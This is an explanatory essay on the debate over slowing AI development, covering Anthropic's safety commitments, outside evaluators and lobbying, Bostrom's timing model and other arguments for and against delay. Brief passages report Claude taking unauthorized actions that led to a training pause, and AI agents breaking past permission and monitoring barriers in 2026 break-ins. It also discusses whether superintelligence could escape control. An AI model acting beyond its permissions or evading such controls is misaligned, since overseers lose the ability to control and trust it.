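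*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written by an insider, defends the change. It argues that the policies were meant as a way to try out safeguards, not as ironclad commitments. Once many developers used a safeguard, or at least agreed that it mattered, governments could more easily require it. That is a reasonable aim for most safeguards, but it suits a promise to pause badly. A company can test its models whatever its rivals do, but a promise to pause matters most when rivals are close behind, which is when the new policy lets Anthropic continue.

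Rivals may also be copying how Anthropic releases its most powerful models. In April 2026 the company announced Mythos, a model it considered too good at breaking into computers for general release, and gave access to roughly 50 partners who could use it to repair their software. Big Technology's *Anthropic's Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI's Spud Next?* reported that OpenAI planned to release a cybersecurity product to a small group in the same way. It also raised the possibilities that "most dangerous" had become a way to advertise "most powerful" and that the companies lacked the computing power to serve everyone. A rival could copy limited release for any of these reasons.

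### Embedded evaluators

OpenAI's quickest imitation of Anthropic was on 12 September 2026, when Amodei committed his company to embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a developer with access like its employees'. Shortly afterwards, Altman posted that OpenAI would do the same, according to NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). This looks like the race to the top working as described, though OpenAI might have done something similar anyway. Altman also said that people at OpenAI had been discussing a slower pace for weeks, as Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported, and the company was under pressure over the break-in at Hugging Face.

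Under the promise, as summarised in 24 Chasa's *Развитието на най-мощните модели с изкуствен интелект трябва да се забави*, the evaluators would have access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment staff. They could publish their main findings on risks, incidents and their own access without editorial control by the company.

A month later Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* described the arrangement in practice. Six METR employees had Anthropic computers and office space, and roughly the same access as the company's risk assessment teams, but they couldn't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic could not veto METR's findings, but it could require narrowly defined redactions. METR could publicly object to those redactions without revealing what they covered. Other evaluators had less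 access, and those at the lowest of three levels needed approval to publish.

Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers published, to protect their trade secrets. One person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. The companies also choose their own evaluators, which worries some experts.

METR's 5 November report found that capability on well-specified tasks inside Anthropic was improving about twice as fast as before, and that most of the speed-up probably came from the company's use of its own AI. According to Tech Trenches, however, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Mowshowitz calls the original commitment excellent but thinks it hasn't fully held up in practice. He writes that even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to hide.

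Outsiders have still learned something important that they would otherwise have had to take Anthropic's word for, and few companies in any industry let critics work in their offices. But information about how a model works can be both a trade secret and the best evidence of its dangers. As long as the developer decides what to redact, readers can't tell how much of that evidence they are missing.

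### Credibility with governments

Anthropic also hopes governments will believe it. A frontier developer can tell legislators things that outsiders don't know, and a warning is more convincing when it costs the speaker money. TIME reported in 2024 that many people in AI safety found Amodei more credible than other executives because he had withheld the first Claude. This reduces the risk only if governments act on what they hear and the company asks for rules that would constrain it.

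Some of Anthropic's record is consistent with the case for careful developers. In June 2025 Amodei opposed a Republican proposal to bar American states from regulating AI for ten years. CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* reports that he wanted a national disclosure requirement instead, partly because companies might become less willing to disclose as their models grew more powerful. Anthropic also endorsed SB 53, California's law on safety frameworks, that year. In November 2026 Amodei asked for a federal law allowing authorities to block the training or release of models without adequate safeguards, and he wanted states to remain free to go further in most areas.

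In October, though, a draft leaked of a bill that Anthropic had been proposing to members of Congress. According to Tech Trenches, the bill would have let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model, and only to prevent an imminent disaster, meaning more than $1 billion in losses or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. It would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, which critics said included parts of SB 53. An Anthropic policy lead then said the company would revise the language on state laws. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, also accuses Anthropic of trying to weaken bills in California and New York.

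Experts told the Associated Press that Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own oversight (*Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety*, 2026). Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for several years. Both can be true, because a company may sincerely want regulation and still prefer a version that suits it.

Even where a law exists, a developer may write many of the rules it has to follow. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its own scaling policy. He takes this as a sign that the company will, if necessary, make one submission for the law and another "for real".

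So far the credibility has had little influence in Washington. President Trump has dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a hoax, and the accord that he and six technology companies signed in September is voluntary. Tegmark argues in Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*, a summary of reporting by Axios, that the race might not have escalated if companies had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law.

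### Whether Anthropic would stop

A careful developer also has to slow down or stop when the evidence calls for it. Amodei has promised to stop if AI can't be built safely, but Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how he would find that out. Anthropic's staff might tell him, and the job-seeker who wrote the early account had the impression that the company would change its whole strategy if given good enough arguments. But nobody had yet tested this, and people who choose to work there mostly accept the strategy already.

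Stopping has become far more expensive since then. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, in the largest stock-market listing on record. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), the company has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with about $70 billion due within twelve months. At its third-quarter rate, its annual revenue would be about $68 billion. It can afford to pause for some months, since it had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments before the listing raised more than $100 billion, and it could keep selling its existing models. It probably could not afford to stop for several years unless it could sell the computing power or renegotiate its commitments.

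Anthropic answers that it has kept investors away from important decisions. It is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance investors' interests with a wider good. The seven co-founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1% of the vote on many questions. Another share lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no ordinary stake in the profits, elect four of the seven directors. The company warned in its prospectus that its decisions may conflict with its financial interests and lower the share price, according to Reuters' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*.

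Public shareholders can't outvote Anthropic's founders or the trust, so the common complaint that Wall Street will now run the company is mostly wrong. But the same arrangement means very few people can overrule the founders. Reuters' *Who controls powerful AI?* notes that Anthropic used an exemption from the usual Nasdaq rules to put Daniela Amodei on the board committee that handles nominations. A voting structure also can't remove a company's need to cover its costs or its leaders' wish to stay ahead.

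The day before the listing, critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They wrote that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company", that it races to build the self-improving AI it warns about, and that it uses its safety reputation to court investors and staff. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) presented the signatories as a rare coalition. They include Soares, Tegmark and Irving, but also a co-founder of Anthropic's competitor xAI and Guillaume Verdon, a well-known advocate of faster AI development. This range shows how widely the company is distrusted, but because some signatories want AI development to go faster, they can't all be objecting that Anthropic fails to slow down.

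Jacob Coxon's criticism is harder to attribute to rivalry. He did research at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he said both companies cared more about beating competitors than about safety. Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*.

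### What Anthropic says it has given up

In October, Amodei replied at length to one of these critics, Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy. Calvin had listed nine things Anthropic had done in the past year, including placing huge orders for computing power, handing more of its research to Claude, and changing its safety commitments. According to 新智元's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026), Calvin thought Anthropic's employees would have found the same list damning if it had described OpenAI.

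Amodei replied with nine decisions that had cost his company money or slowed it down. The largest was to delay the public release of a Mythos-class model. By his account, Anthropic had trained the model by February 2026 but waited until June, when its safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks were ready. He thinks this probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He also pointed out that Anthropic had turned away firms under Chinese control, as *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reported.

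Outsiders have some reason to believe Anthropic's explanation for Mythos. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, admitted that he was taking the company's word for the danger. But Anthropic had shown many of the flaws the model had found, major technology and security firms were cooperating with it, and he thought inventing a danger would quickly have backfired. How much Anthropic gave up is less certain, since only the company knows how far ahead it was and how much it could have sold.

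Mythos shows that Anthropic will give up sales for months. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic would stop developing AI, because a developer can withhold a model from customers and still use it to build the next one. Other measures are more direct evidence. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that reassigned teams had to meet security criteria before returning to their old work. In November, Anthropic announced its six-week training delay and began a trial in which it won't use a new frontier model for capabilities research until 14 days after training ends. It had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving over a hundred more, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

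All of these measures required some sacrifice, but none would have made Anthropic lose its place at the frontier. Mowshowitz thinks the company sometimes does the right thing when it is against its near-term interests and sometimes doesn't. Amodei himself writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", and gives this as a reason for legislation.

### The lead, and how high the top is

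Amodei admits that the race to the top works better from the front, because a leading company can push the others harder to improve, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He says that Anthropic has handled this tension imperfectly for six years and made many mistakes, but that its record supports the strategy overall.

Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is running two races, one towards superintelligence and one towards better safety practices, and drawing its rivals into both. He considers the "top" of the second race still woefully inadequate. If he is right, a world in which every developer matched Anthropic would be safer than one in which they all behaved like the worst of them, but it would still be unsafe and might reach superintelligence sooner. Someone who thinks moderate care is enough will find this trade-off much more attractive, because bringing every developer up to Anthropic's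 level would then remove most of the danger.

He also asks why a company has to lead, when it could race to the top from second place or from a tie for first. Amodei concedes in a footnote that the strategy still works to some extent from behind, but less powerfully. Anthropic is therefore justified in staying in front only if the extra influence of first place reduces the risk by more than the extra acceleration increases it.

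## The case against slowing: what delay costs

About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from disease and old age. People who oppose slowing AI think it could one day prevent most of these deaths, so they see each month of delay as a loss of lives. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies, wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives."

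Their argument has some historical support. Average life expectancy at birth was about 32 years in 1900 and is about 73 today. Vaccination ended smallpox, which had killed some 300 million people in the twentieth century alone. Restraint has also harmed people, as in Grace's example of the ban on strep A vaccine trials.

But hardly any of those technologies could have killed everyone, and if one had, nobody would be here to record it. Their record is good evidence that AI will bring large benefits if people keep control of it, but much weaker evidence that they will keep control.

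### Bostrom's timing model

Bostrom (2026) states the argument mathematically in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He thinks building superintelligence is like risky surgery for severe heart disease, not Russian roulette. The patient may die on the operating table but will die anyway without the operation, so it may make sense to wait for a better surgeon, but not for too long.

Bostrom asks which launch date would give people alive today the most years of life. He takes what philosophers call a person-affecting view, which counts only people who already exist.

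His simplest calculation allows only two choices, launching superintelligence now or never. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he supposes, medicine could keep everyone's yearly chance of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give them about 1,400 years. If launching has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

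which means when *x* is below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom warned that calling a 97% risk "acceptable" on this basis would be highly misleading, because the calculation ignores so much.

One thing it ignores is that people can wait while researchers make AI safer. The timing model adds this:

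1. Before launch, everyone has a 2.5% chance of dying each year, which matches an average of 40 years left.
2. The risk that launching kills everyone starts at *p* and falls by a fixed fraction *g* each year. After *t* years it is *P*(*t*) = *p* × (1 − *g*)^*t*.
3. If the launch succeeds, everyone still alive can expect another 1,400 years.
4. The best launch date is the one with the highest expected number of years.

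The expected number of years is

*E*(*t*) = 40 × (1 − e^(−*t*/40)) + e^(−*t*/40) × (1 − *P*(*t*)) × 1,400.

The first part is the life people can expect before the launch. The second is the chance of living to see the launch, times the chance that it goes well, times the 1,400 years that follow. Since 1,400 is so much larger than 40, the second part almost entirely determines the result. Waiting makes success more likely but leaves fewer people alive to benefit from it.

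These are some of the best delays Bostrom finds:

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk today 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

(Bostrom's own table has 14.3 years where this one has 31.4. A commenter noticed the error, and Bostrom's formula gives the larger figure.)

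Long delays are best only when the risk starts high and safety work reduces it slowly. If the risk falls fast, people soon have little to gain by waiting longer. If it hardly falls at all, people die during the wait and the launch is almost no safer. With no safety progress, launching at once is better than never launching, even at a 95% risk.

Other assumptions can lengthen or shorten the best delay. With a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, the best delay was 8 months. If people discount the future by 3% a year, it grows to 2.6 years, because distant centuries lose most of their value. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, the best delay falls to zero. If people also value an extra decade less when they already have centuries ahead of them, it rises to 1.1 years. The risk at launch after that delay is still about 18%.

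The best launch date also differs from person to person. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose from an early launch, and the old and sick have less time to wait. Bostrom thinks giving extra weight to the worst off usually favours an earlier launch. The opposite follows if a life is complete at about seventy, because then the young have most to lose and the old have little to gain. He rejects that idea because he suspects that extra years seem worth little only because old age now often brings illness and loneliness.

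### Hurrying first and pausing later

Safety research may go faster once researchers have the actual system to study. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, developers can launch after five years. The risk then falls at 70% a year for about four months, at 25% a year for the next year, and slowly after that. Together, the two fast periods remove nearly half of the remaining risk. The best pause at that point is about nine months if launching today would carry a 20% risk, and about sixteen months if it would carry a 50% risk.

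If people could also choose when the capability arrives, in the 20% case they would do best to reach it immediately and then pause for sixteen months. Bostrom summarizes this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth."

So his argument against slowing now is partly an argument for pausing later. It depends on the burst of safety progress, which he assumes rather than derives from evidence. Alexander's fallback plan relies on a similar assumption, which MIRI rejects.

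Waiting also gives people time to find out how dangerous the system is. When Bostrom treats the starting risk as unknown in the five-year scenario and adds imperfect safety tests, the average wait grows from 1.3 years to 3.2, and the average risk at launch falls from about 20% to 17%. In another scenario the tests shorten the wait, because good results justify launching sooner.

Bostrom lists many ways a real pause could go wrong. It might push research into secret military programmes, create an overhang, hand the lead to less careful developers, or harden into a permanent ban. If it came too early, people might dismiss the next call for one. One commenter replied that most of these outcomes describe a failed pause. That is true, but anyone deciding whether to campaign for a pause has to consider the chance that it will fail. Bostrom writes that his analysis doesn't by itself support any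 particular policy.

### What a one-year delay has to achieve

About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is roughly 0.75% of the world's 8.3 billion people. If superintelligence would end nearly all deaths, then during a one-year delay about 0.75% of the people now alive would die who would otherwise have lived. For people now alive, the delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points.

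The exact threshold is a little lower, because people who die during the wait would have benefited only if the launch had gone well. The delay has to remove about 0.6 percentage points of risk if the risk is 20%, and about 0.4 if it is 50%. Safety work that reduces a 20% risk by a tenth in a year removes 2 points, which is more than enough. But if the risk is only 5%, the same rate of progress removes half a point, which is not enough. People who think the risk is a few per cent therefore have a real case for haste, at least if they count only those now alive and expect AI to end nearly all deaths.

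Changing either of those conditions lowers the threshold. The figures below are for a low starting risk.

| Deaths AI would prevent | People who count | Fall in risk needed from a one-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all | Those alive today | 0.75 points |
| Half | Those alive today | 0.375 points |
| A tenth | Those alive today | 0.075 points |
| Nearly all | Those alive today and as many future people | 0.375 points |
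| Nearly all | Those alive today and ten times as many future people | 0.07 points |

A one-year delay would push the cures back by a year even if they took ten years to arrive, so a slow arrival matters less than one might expect. The chance that ordinary medicine would soon have found them anyway matters more. A commenter complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely this is, although he does calculate its effect. If death rates fell before launch to the level he expects from superintelligence, the best pause in the five-year scenario with a 50% risk would grow from 1.3 to 6.3 years.

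Bostrom's timing model also overstates the harm of short delays, because everyone in it has a 2.5% chance of dying each year, more than three times the actual death rate of about 0.75%. The 2.5% matches the roughly 40 years people have left on average, but people die mostly in old age, and most people alive today are not old. Putting 0.75% into his formula, with a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, lengthens the best delay from 8 months to about 11 years. This overcorrects, since the people now alive will die at a faster rate as they age. But for a delay of a year or two, 0.75% is much more accurate than 2.5%.

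The average also doesn't show who gets the longer lives. Another commenter asked what would happen if only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires got them. Average life expectancy would then rise by about four hours, and in the simplest calculation, the highest risk worth taking would drop from 97% to roughly 1 in 80,000. In his calculations, Bostrom assumes that everyone gets the treatment and that nothing worse than death can happen to the survivors. Some commenters thought something worse could happen if a few people controlled superintelligence and could do as they liked with everyone else.

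Someone can also want a delay for entirely selfish reasons. In *full speed ahead*, Häggström calls Bostrom's accelerationism "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. Bostrom's own table gives delays of years for a person who thinks the risk is high and that safety work can reduce it.

### Present people and future people

Counting future people can change the best launch date more than any of these adjustments. One commenter reran Bostrom's model on the assumption that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for all later generations. With a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, the best launch date moved from 8 months away to 11 years away. The life expectancy of those making the sacrifice fell from 1,120 years to 1,008.

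A person who cares only about humanity's survival would wait longer still. Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021) compares the risk of launching superintelligence with the risk of other catastrophes that builds up during the wait. The best time to launch is when another year of safety work would reduce the first risk by no more than the year adds to the second. With Carlsmith's illustrative 0.1% chance of another catastrophe each year, and the same 20% launch risk falling by 10% a year, the wait is about 29 years. If other dangers add 0.5% a year, the wait is about 14 years, and the risk at launch is 4.5%. Binder was surprised by how easily accepting a risk of a few per cent could turn out to be rational for humanity. He also worried that selfish people would accept larger risks, so spreading safety techniques might encourage them to launch and would not always reduce the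 danger.

Several commenters thought Bostrom should not have started from a person-affecting view. One pointed out that if earlier generations had followed it, they would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality, and humanity might have died out long ago. Another noted that the simplest calculation treats a 97% chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 97% of people, provided the survivors get their 1,400 years of life. Most people would find it monstrous to accept those certain deaths, but the gamble is worse for anyone who cares at all whether humanity continues, because it would probably leave nobody alive.

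Bostrom answered that killing people by lottery may differ morally from letting technology advance, and that some people mind unequal outcomes more than shared risks. He also said he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but studied it because it might be one part of a more plausible view. His launch dates are therefore not advice about what humanity ought to do.

A defender of the view argued that it is close to what most people care about, because birth rates are falling and politics is mostly about the living. In a survey by Schubert and colleagues, people asked in the plainest way did not judge human extinction to be uniquely bad, but more did when prompted to consider the long-term consequences. A critic of Bostrom's paper imagined that everyone became infertile but lived out a happy life. The critic argued that almost any politician would call this a catastrophe,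 although no existing person would die sooner.

### Barnett's case against a pause

Matthew Barnett goes further than Bostrom. He co-founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate human work, so he has a stake in rapid progress. In the same discussion, he argued that a pause would probably do grave harm to billions of living people by delaying medical progress. He thinks policy should usually put people who are alive now or will soon exist ahead of speculation about what might happen in millions of years. If each of more than 10²³ possible future people has significant moral weight, he says, everyone now alive counts for almost nothing by comparison. He would reject any view with that implication even if he thought AI was more dangerous than he does.

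This is a serious objection to anyone who would sacrifice people alive today for a tiny increase in the odds of a vast future. But most arguments for delay rest on much weaker assumptions. In the table above, if we count only as many future people as are alive today, the reduction in risk that a delay has to achieve is halved. Even if we count no future people, delay is still worthwhile when the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year. Barnett accepts that his case for acceleration depends largely on the risk being low.

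Another commenter objected to the word "harm", arguing that a scientist who retires a year before finding a cure hasn't harmed the patients who die in the meantime, whereas a factory that gives people cancer has. Barnett replied that a government that forbids the research is more like a gunman who stops a surgeon from operating. He is right that force makes a moral difference, but his example leaves out the danger to everyone else. If an operation had a 5% chance of killing the whole town, the town could reasonably stop the surgeon, even though the patient might die as a result. The patient's death would still count against stopping him, and supporters of a pause have to accept that deaths resulting from the delay would count against a pause too.

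### Growth against the risk of extinction

Delay also costs money. If AI would raise the world's growth rate by one percentage point, starting a year late would leave output about 1% lower in each later year. In today's economy, that is more than $1 trillion a year. How much risk is worth taking to avoid that loss depends on how much better off people are for being richer.

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), as Bostrom summarises it, the economist Charles Jones considers how long a planner should run AI that speeds up growth but has a constant chance each year of causing extinction. The answer depends heavily on how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer.

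A stripped-down example shows why. Suppose AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year and has a 1% chance of causing extinction each year. Suppose also that a year of life is now worth six times what a person consumes in it. The planner should keep AI running as long as

growth rate ÷ yearly risk > value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption.

The left side is 10. The right side starts at 6 and rises over time, because people who already have plenty gain less from consuming more and have more to lose by dying.

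How soon it reaches 10 depends on people's tastes. If every doubling of consumption brings the same gain, however rich people already are, the planner should run AI for 40 years. By then, people would be 55 times richer if they survived, but there would be a 33% chance that AI had wiped them out. If each doubling brings only half the gain of the one before, the planner should stop after about four and a half years. People would then be 57% richer, and the total risk would be a little over 4%.

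In the second case, the value of wealth has an upper limit, so even infinite consumption would justify a one-off extinction risk of at most 14%. Longer lives can justify a larger risk because they add years of life, which is also what extinction takes away. If AI doubled everyone's remaining years and made nobody richer, a planner who valued all years equally would accept a risk of up to 50%. Bostrom reports the same effect in Jones's model, where the planner tolerates a much larger total risk once AI also reduces mortality.

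So promises of wealth alone are a rather weak reason to take a large risk with everyone's life, and the case against slowing gets most of its strength from medicine. Jones's model also assumes a constant yearly risk, which is a poor fit for the present dispute because the main reason to wait is that safety research might reduce that risk. Houlden (2024) explored an extension of the model in which pausing or investing in safety reduces it.

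### Whether faster growth shortens the danger

Growth might also make people safer. Leopold Aschenbrenner made this argument in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2020), and later developed it with the economist Philip Trammell. He suggested that humanity may be in a "time of perils", able to build technologies that could destroy it but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. As people get richer, they value further consumption less and survival more, so they become willing to pay for safety. Faster growth brings that point nearer, and can improve the chance of long-run survival even if it raises the danger for a while.

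Suppose the dangerous period lasts 100 years, with a 0.2% chance of catastrophe each year. The total risk is about 18%. If growth is twice as fast and the period lasts only 50 years, the total risk falls below 10%. Even if the faster pace raises the yearly risk to 0.3%, the total is still lower, at 14%.

This argument works well for dangers that build up over time, such as nuclear war, which has some chance of happening every year. It works less well for superintelligence if most of the danger comes from launching it at all, because humanity would face that danger once however fast it got there, and hurrying would leave less time to prepare. The argument also relies on people spending their new wealth on safety, which competing companies may not do. It doesn't require growth to come from frontier AI, either. The world could slow the most dangerous research and still get richer in other ways,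 though more slowly if AI would have been the main source of growth.

### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor oppose drastic restrictions on AI. They argue that AI will probably change the world as electricity did, profoundly but over decades. After researchers invent a method, somebody has to build useful products with it. Hospitals, businesses and governments then have to reorganise their work around those products, which takes a long time, especially where mistakes can kill. Society therefore has time, they conclude, to find problems and deal with them.

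They also doubt that a superintelligence would escape human control. They think power, meaning the ability to change the world, matters more than intelligence, and that people can decide how much power an AI system gets. They would rely on familiar methods such as monitoring, audits, limited permissions and automatic shut-offs. They expect less from training an AI model to be harmless, since the same output can be harmless or harmful depending on its use. A request for a persuasive email often looks the same whether the user wants to sell shoes or steal passwords, so email filters and web browsers are better places to stop the theft.

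Narayanan and Kapoor favor a policy they call resilience, which means preparing society to withstand and recover from accidents and misuse, whichever AI models people have. They think confining advanced AI to a few approved developers would make things worse, because it would concentrate power and let a single failure affect everyone.

The hardest case for this view is an AI company that uses its own products, because it can put a new model to work on AI research without waiting for hospitals or regulators. METR found a speed-up inside Anthropic, which suggests that adoption there is already quick. A dangerous system could therefore exist in a laboratory while the rest of the economy had barely changed.

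The break-ins of 2026 provide evidence for both sides. The agents got past the kind of barriers that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on, but they did little damage, and the companies had a chance to repair the barriers afterwards. Resilience is a good policy for harms of that size, but it can't be the whole answer to extinction, because nobody would be left to recover. Even for smaller harms, resilience takes time to put in place, which is a reason to slow down if society isn't ready.

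The view that AI is a normal technology is also hard to reconcile with Bostrom's, although people can use both to argue against slowing. A one-year delay would lead to far fewer than 62 million deaths if AI spreads over decades and prevents only some deaths. But if AI can end ageing within a few years of launch, it is much harder to believe that it is a normal technology and that it could not get out of control.

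## The case for slowing only under certain conditions

The value of a delay depends on when it happens, who takes part and what they do with the time. Someone who holds this view can support one slowdown and oppose another. Carlsmith published a long statement of this view in March 2026.

### Why Carlsmith wants restraint

Carlsmith's main reason is that safety work takes time. Developers need enough time at each stage to make sure the next generation of AI won't destroy humanity. He hopes AI will do much of the research, because human researchers are few and slow, but he thinks the amount of time will still matter. Some people oppose all restraint yet admit that humanity might need it to survive. He writes that their position amounts to "our plan is to die" in the cases where humanity does need it.

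He therefore favours "building the brakes", whether or not governments use them yet.

Carlsmith thinks the AI race may be closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma. Many people treat it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. They think trying to slow down is useless because rivals will race anyway. In a stag hunt, each hunter wants to join the hunt if the other does, and to go after smaller game if the other won't. In Carlsmith's example of two rival countries, racing lowers the risk of extinction if the rival races too, but raises it if the rival holds back. If both governments care enough about survival, each will want to do what it expects the other to do, so a government that assumes its rival will cheat may lead it to cheat. He adds that a government that doesn't believe in the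 danger may race regardless.

### How restraint can do harm

Carlsmith's greatest worry about restraint is that it might concentrate power. The problem starts when someone has to decide who may resume development. Inside one country, a regulator can read a company's safety case, including trade secrets, and keep it from competitors. A neutral body could not easily do this for the United States and China, because the Americans would expect anything they showed Chinese inspectors to reach Beijing at once. The two countries could share all their methods, but the leader would then give up its lead. They could also merge their projects, or one country could become strong enough to impose the rules on everybody, but either would put control of AI in very few hands.

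A stop with no procedure for resuming would avoid this difficulty. Carlsmith doubts that anyone could keep one going for decades, because governments can find large collections of chips but can't easily find people working on better algorithms. He cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would take a little over two years to catch up with a leader who stood still, and one with a hundredth would take about four and a half. Progress would probably be slower during a pause, since researchers would have fewer chips for experiments. But confirming that nobody was researching algorithms would take surveillance that he finds frightening in itself. He guesses that a large coalition could hold back dangerous systems for at least a few years.

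That limit affects how people can use the time. Yudkowsky and Soares would use it to raise human intelligence, so that smarter people could work out how to align AI. Carlsmith expects most versions of this to take more than a decade. He prefers to have AI do alignment research during the slowdown. That requires chips and fairly capable models, so the rules have to allow both.

He also asks supporters of restraint to accept that they might have to change their minds. As people learn more, the downsides of the available slowdowns could outweigh the benefits, even while AI still poses a serious risk.

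### The July statement

By the time AI company employees published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) in July, many people inside the industry wanted a way to slow development too. *Pacing the Frontier* now has 1,386 signatories, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. They ask the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI research, but they don't ask anyone to slow down yet. They want these tools because society may need more time, while every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

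Some signatories attached conditions. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, wrote that pacing would work only if it was international, and that "a bad implementation can make things worse." John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

The request depends on two claims, that AI companies are close to automating their own research and that this is dangerous. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, written for the Institute for Progress, a think tank, Fist and Khan take both claims seriously but are not sure of either. They warn that slowing AI could delay cures and other large benefits, and they recommend preparations that would have only small downsides if the fears turn out to be overblown.

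Leicht (2026) argues in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that pacing differs from a pause because it works in both directions. Developers would speed up when security and society's defences were good enough, and slow down when they weren't. He complained in November that nobody knew what this would mean in practice. Several people had proposed answers by the end of the month.

### Amodei's principles and waiting period

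Amodei thinks that even "an extra year or two" before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for alignment. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* quotes this from his September essay. In November, Amodei listed five things he wants in an American law:

1. **Risk assessments.** A company would assess each frontier model when it starts training it and again when it starts using it internally. It would also disclose serious incidents.
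2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test the models.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to admit them, not only those that volunteer.
4. **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** This means the use of AI models to build more capable AI models, which then do the same.
5. **Pacing the frontier.** The government could block models that reach certain capability thresholds if safety and security haven't improved to match.

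The speed limit is the newest of these ideas. Companies have used models for years to filter training data and to make calculations on their chips more efficient. At the other extreme, each model would build its successor with no human involvement. Amodei thinks today's models can't do this but may be able to soon, and that no company should let them. He proposes a waiting period to separate the two kinds of use. For the first 60 to 90 days, nobody could use a significantly more capable frontier model to make later models more capable, and an agency could lengthen the wait. He compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The wait would keep the process from accelerating out of control and give people time to study each model before it helps build another.

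Anthropic's own trial of a 14-day wait exempts safety work. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, says the company may lengthen the wait.

Anthropic put off pretraining from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. Amodei says that no safety or security incident prompted the delay, and that the company will wait longer if its safety and security aren't good enough by January.

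### OpenAI's thresholds

OpenAI's leaders would tie the pace of AI development to a measurement. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published by OpenAI on 22 November, Pachocki proposed that developers agree on a limit and not cross it until they reach a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Eight days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argued more broadly for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. These limits could rise as safety methods and people's own abilities improve. In their view, even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if people were vastly unable to understand it.

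The measurement is log-perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to each of the *N* pieces of text that actually came next, then

log-perplexity = −(log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*_N) ÷ *N*.

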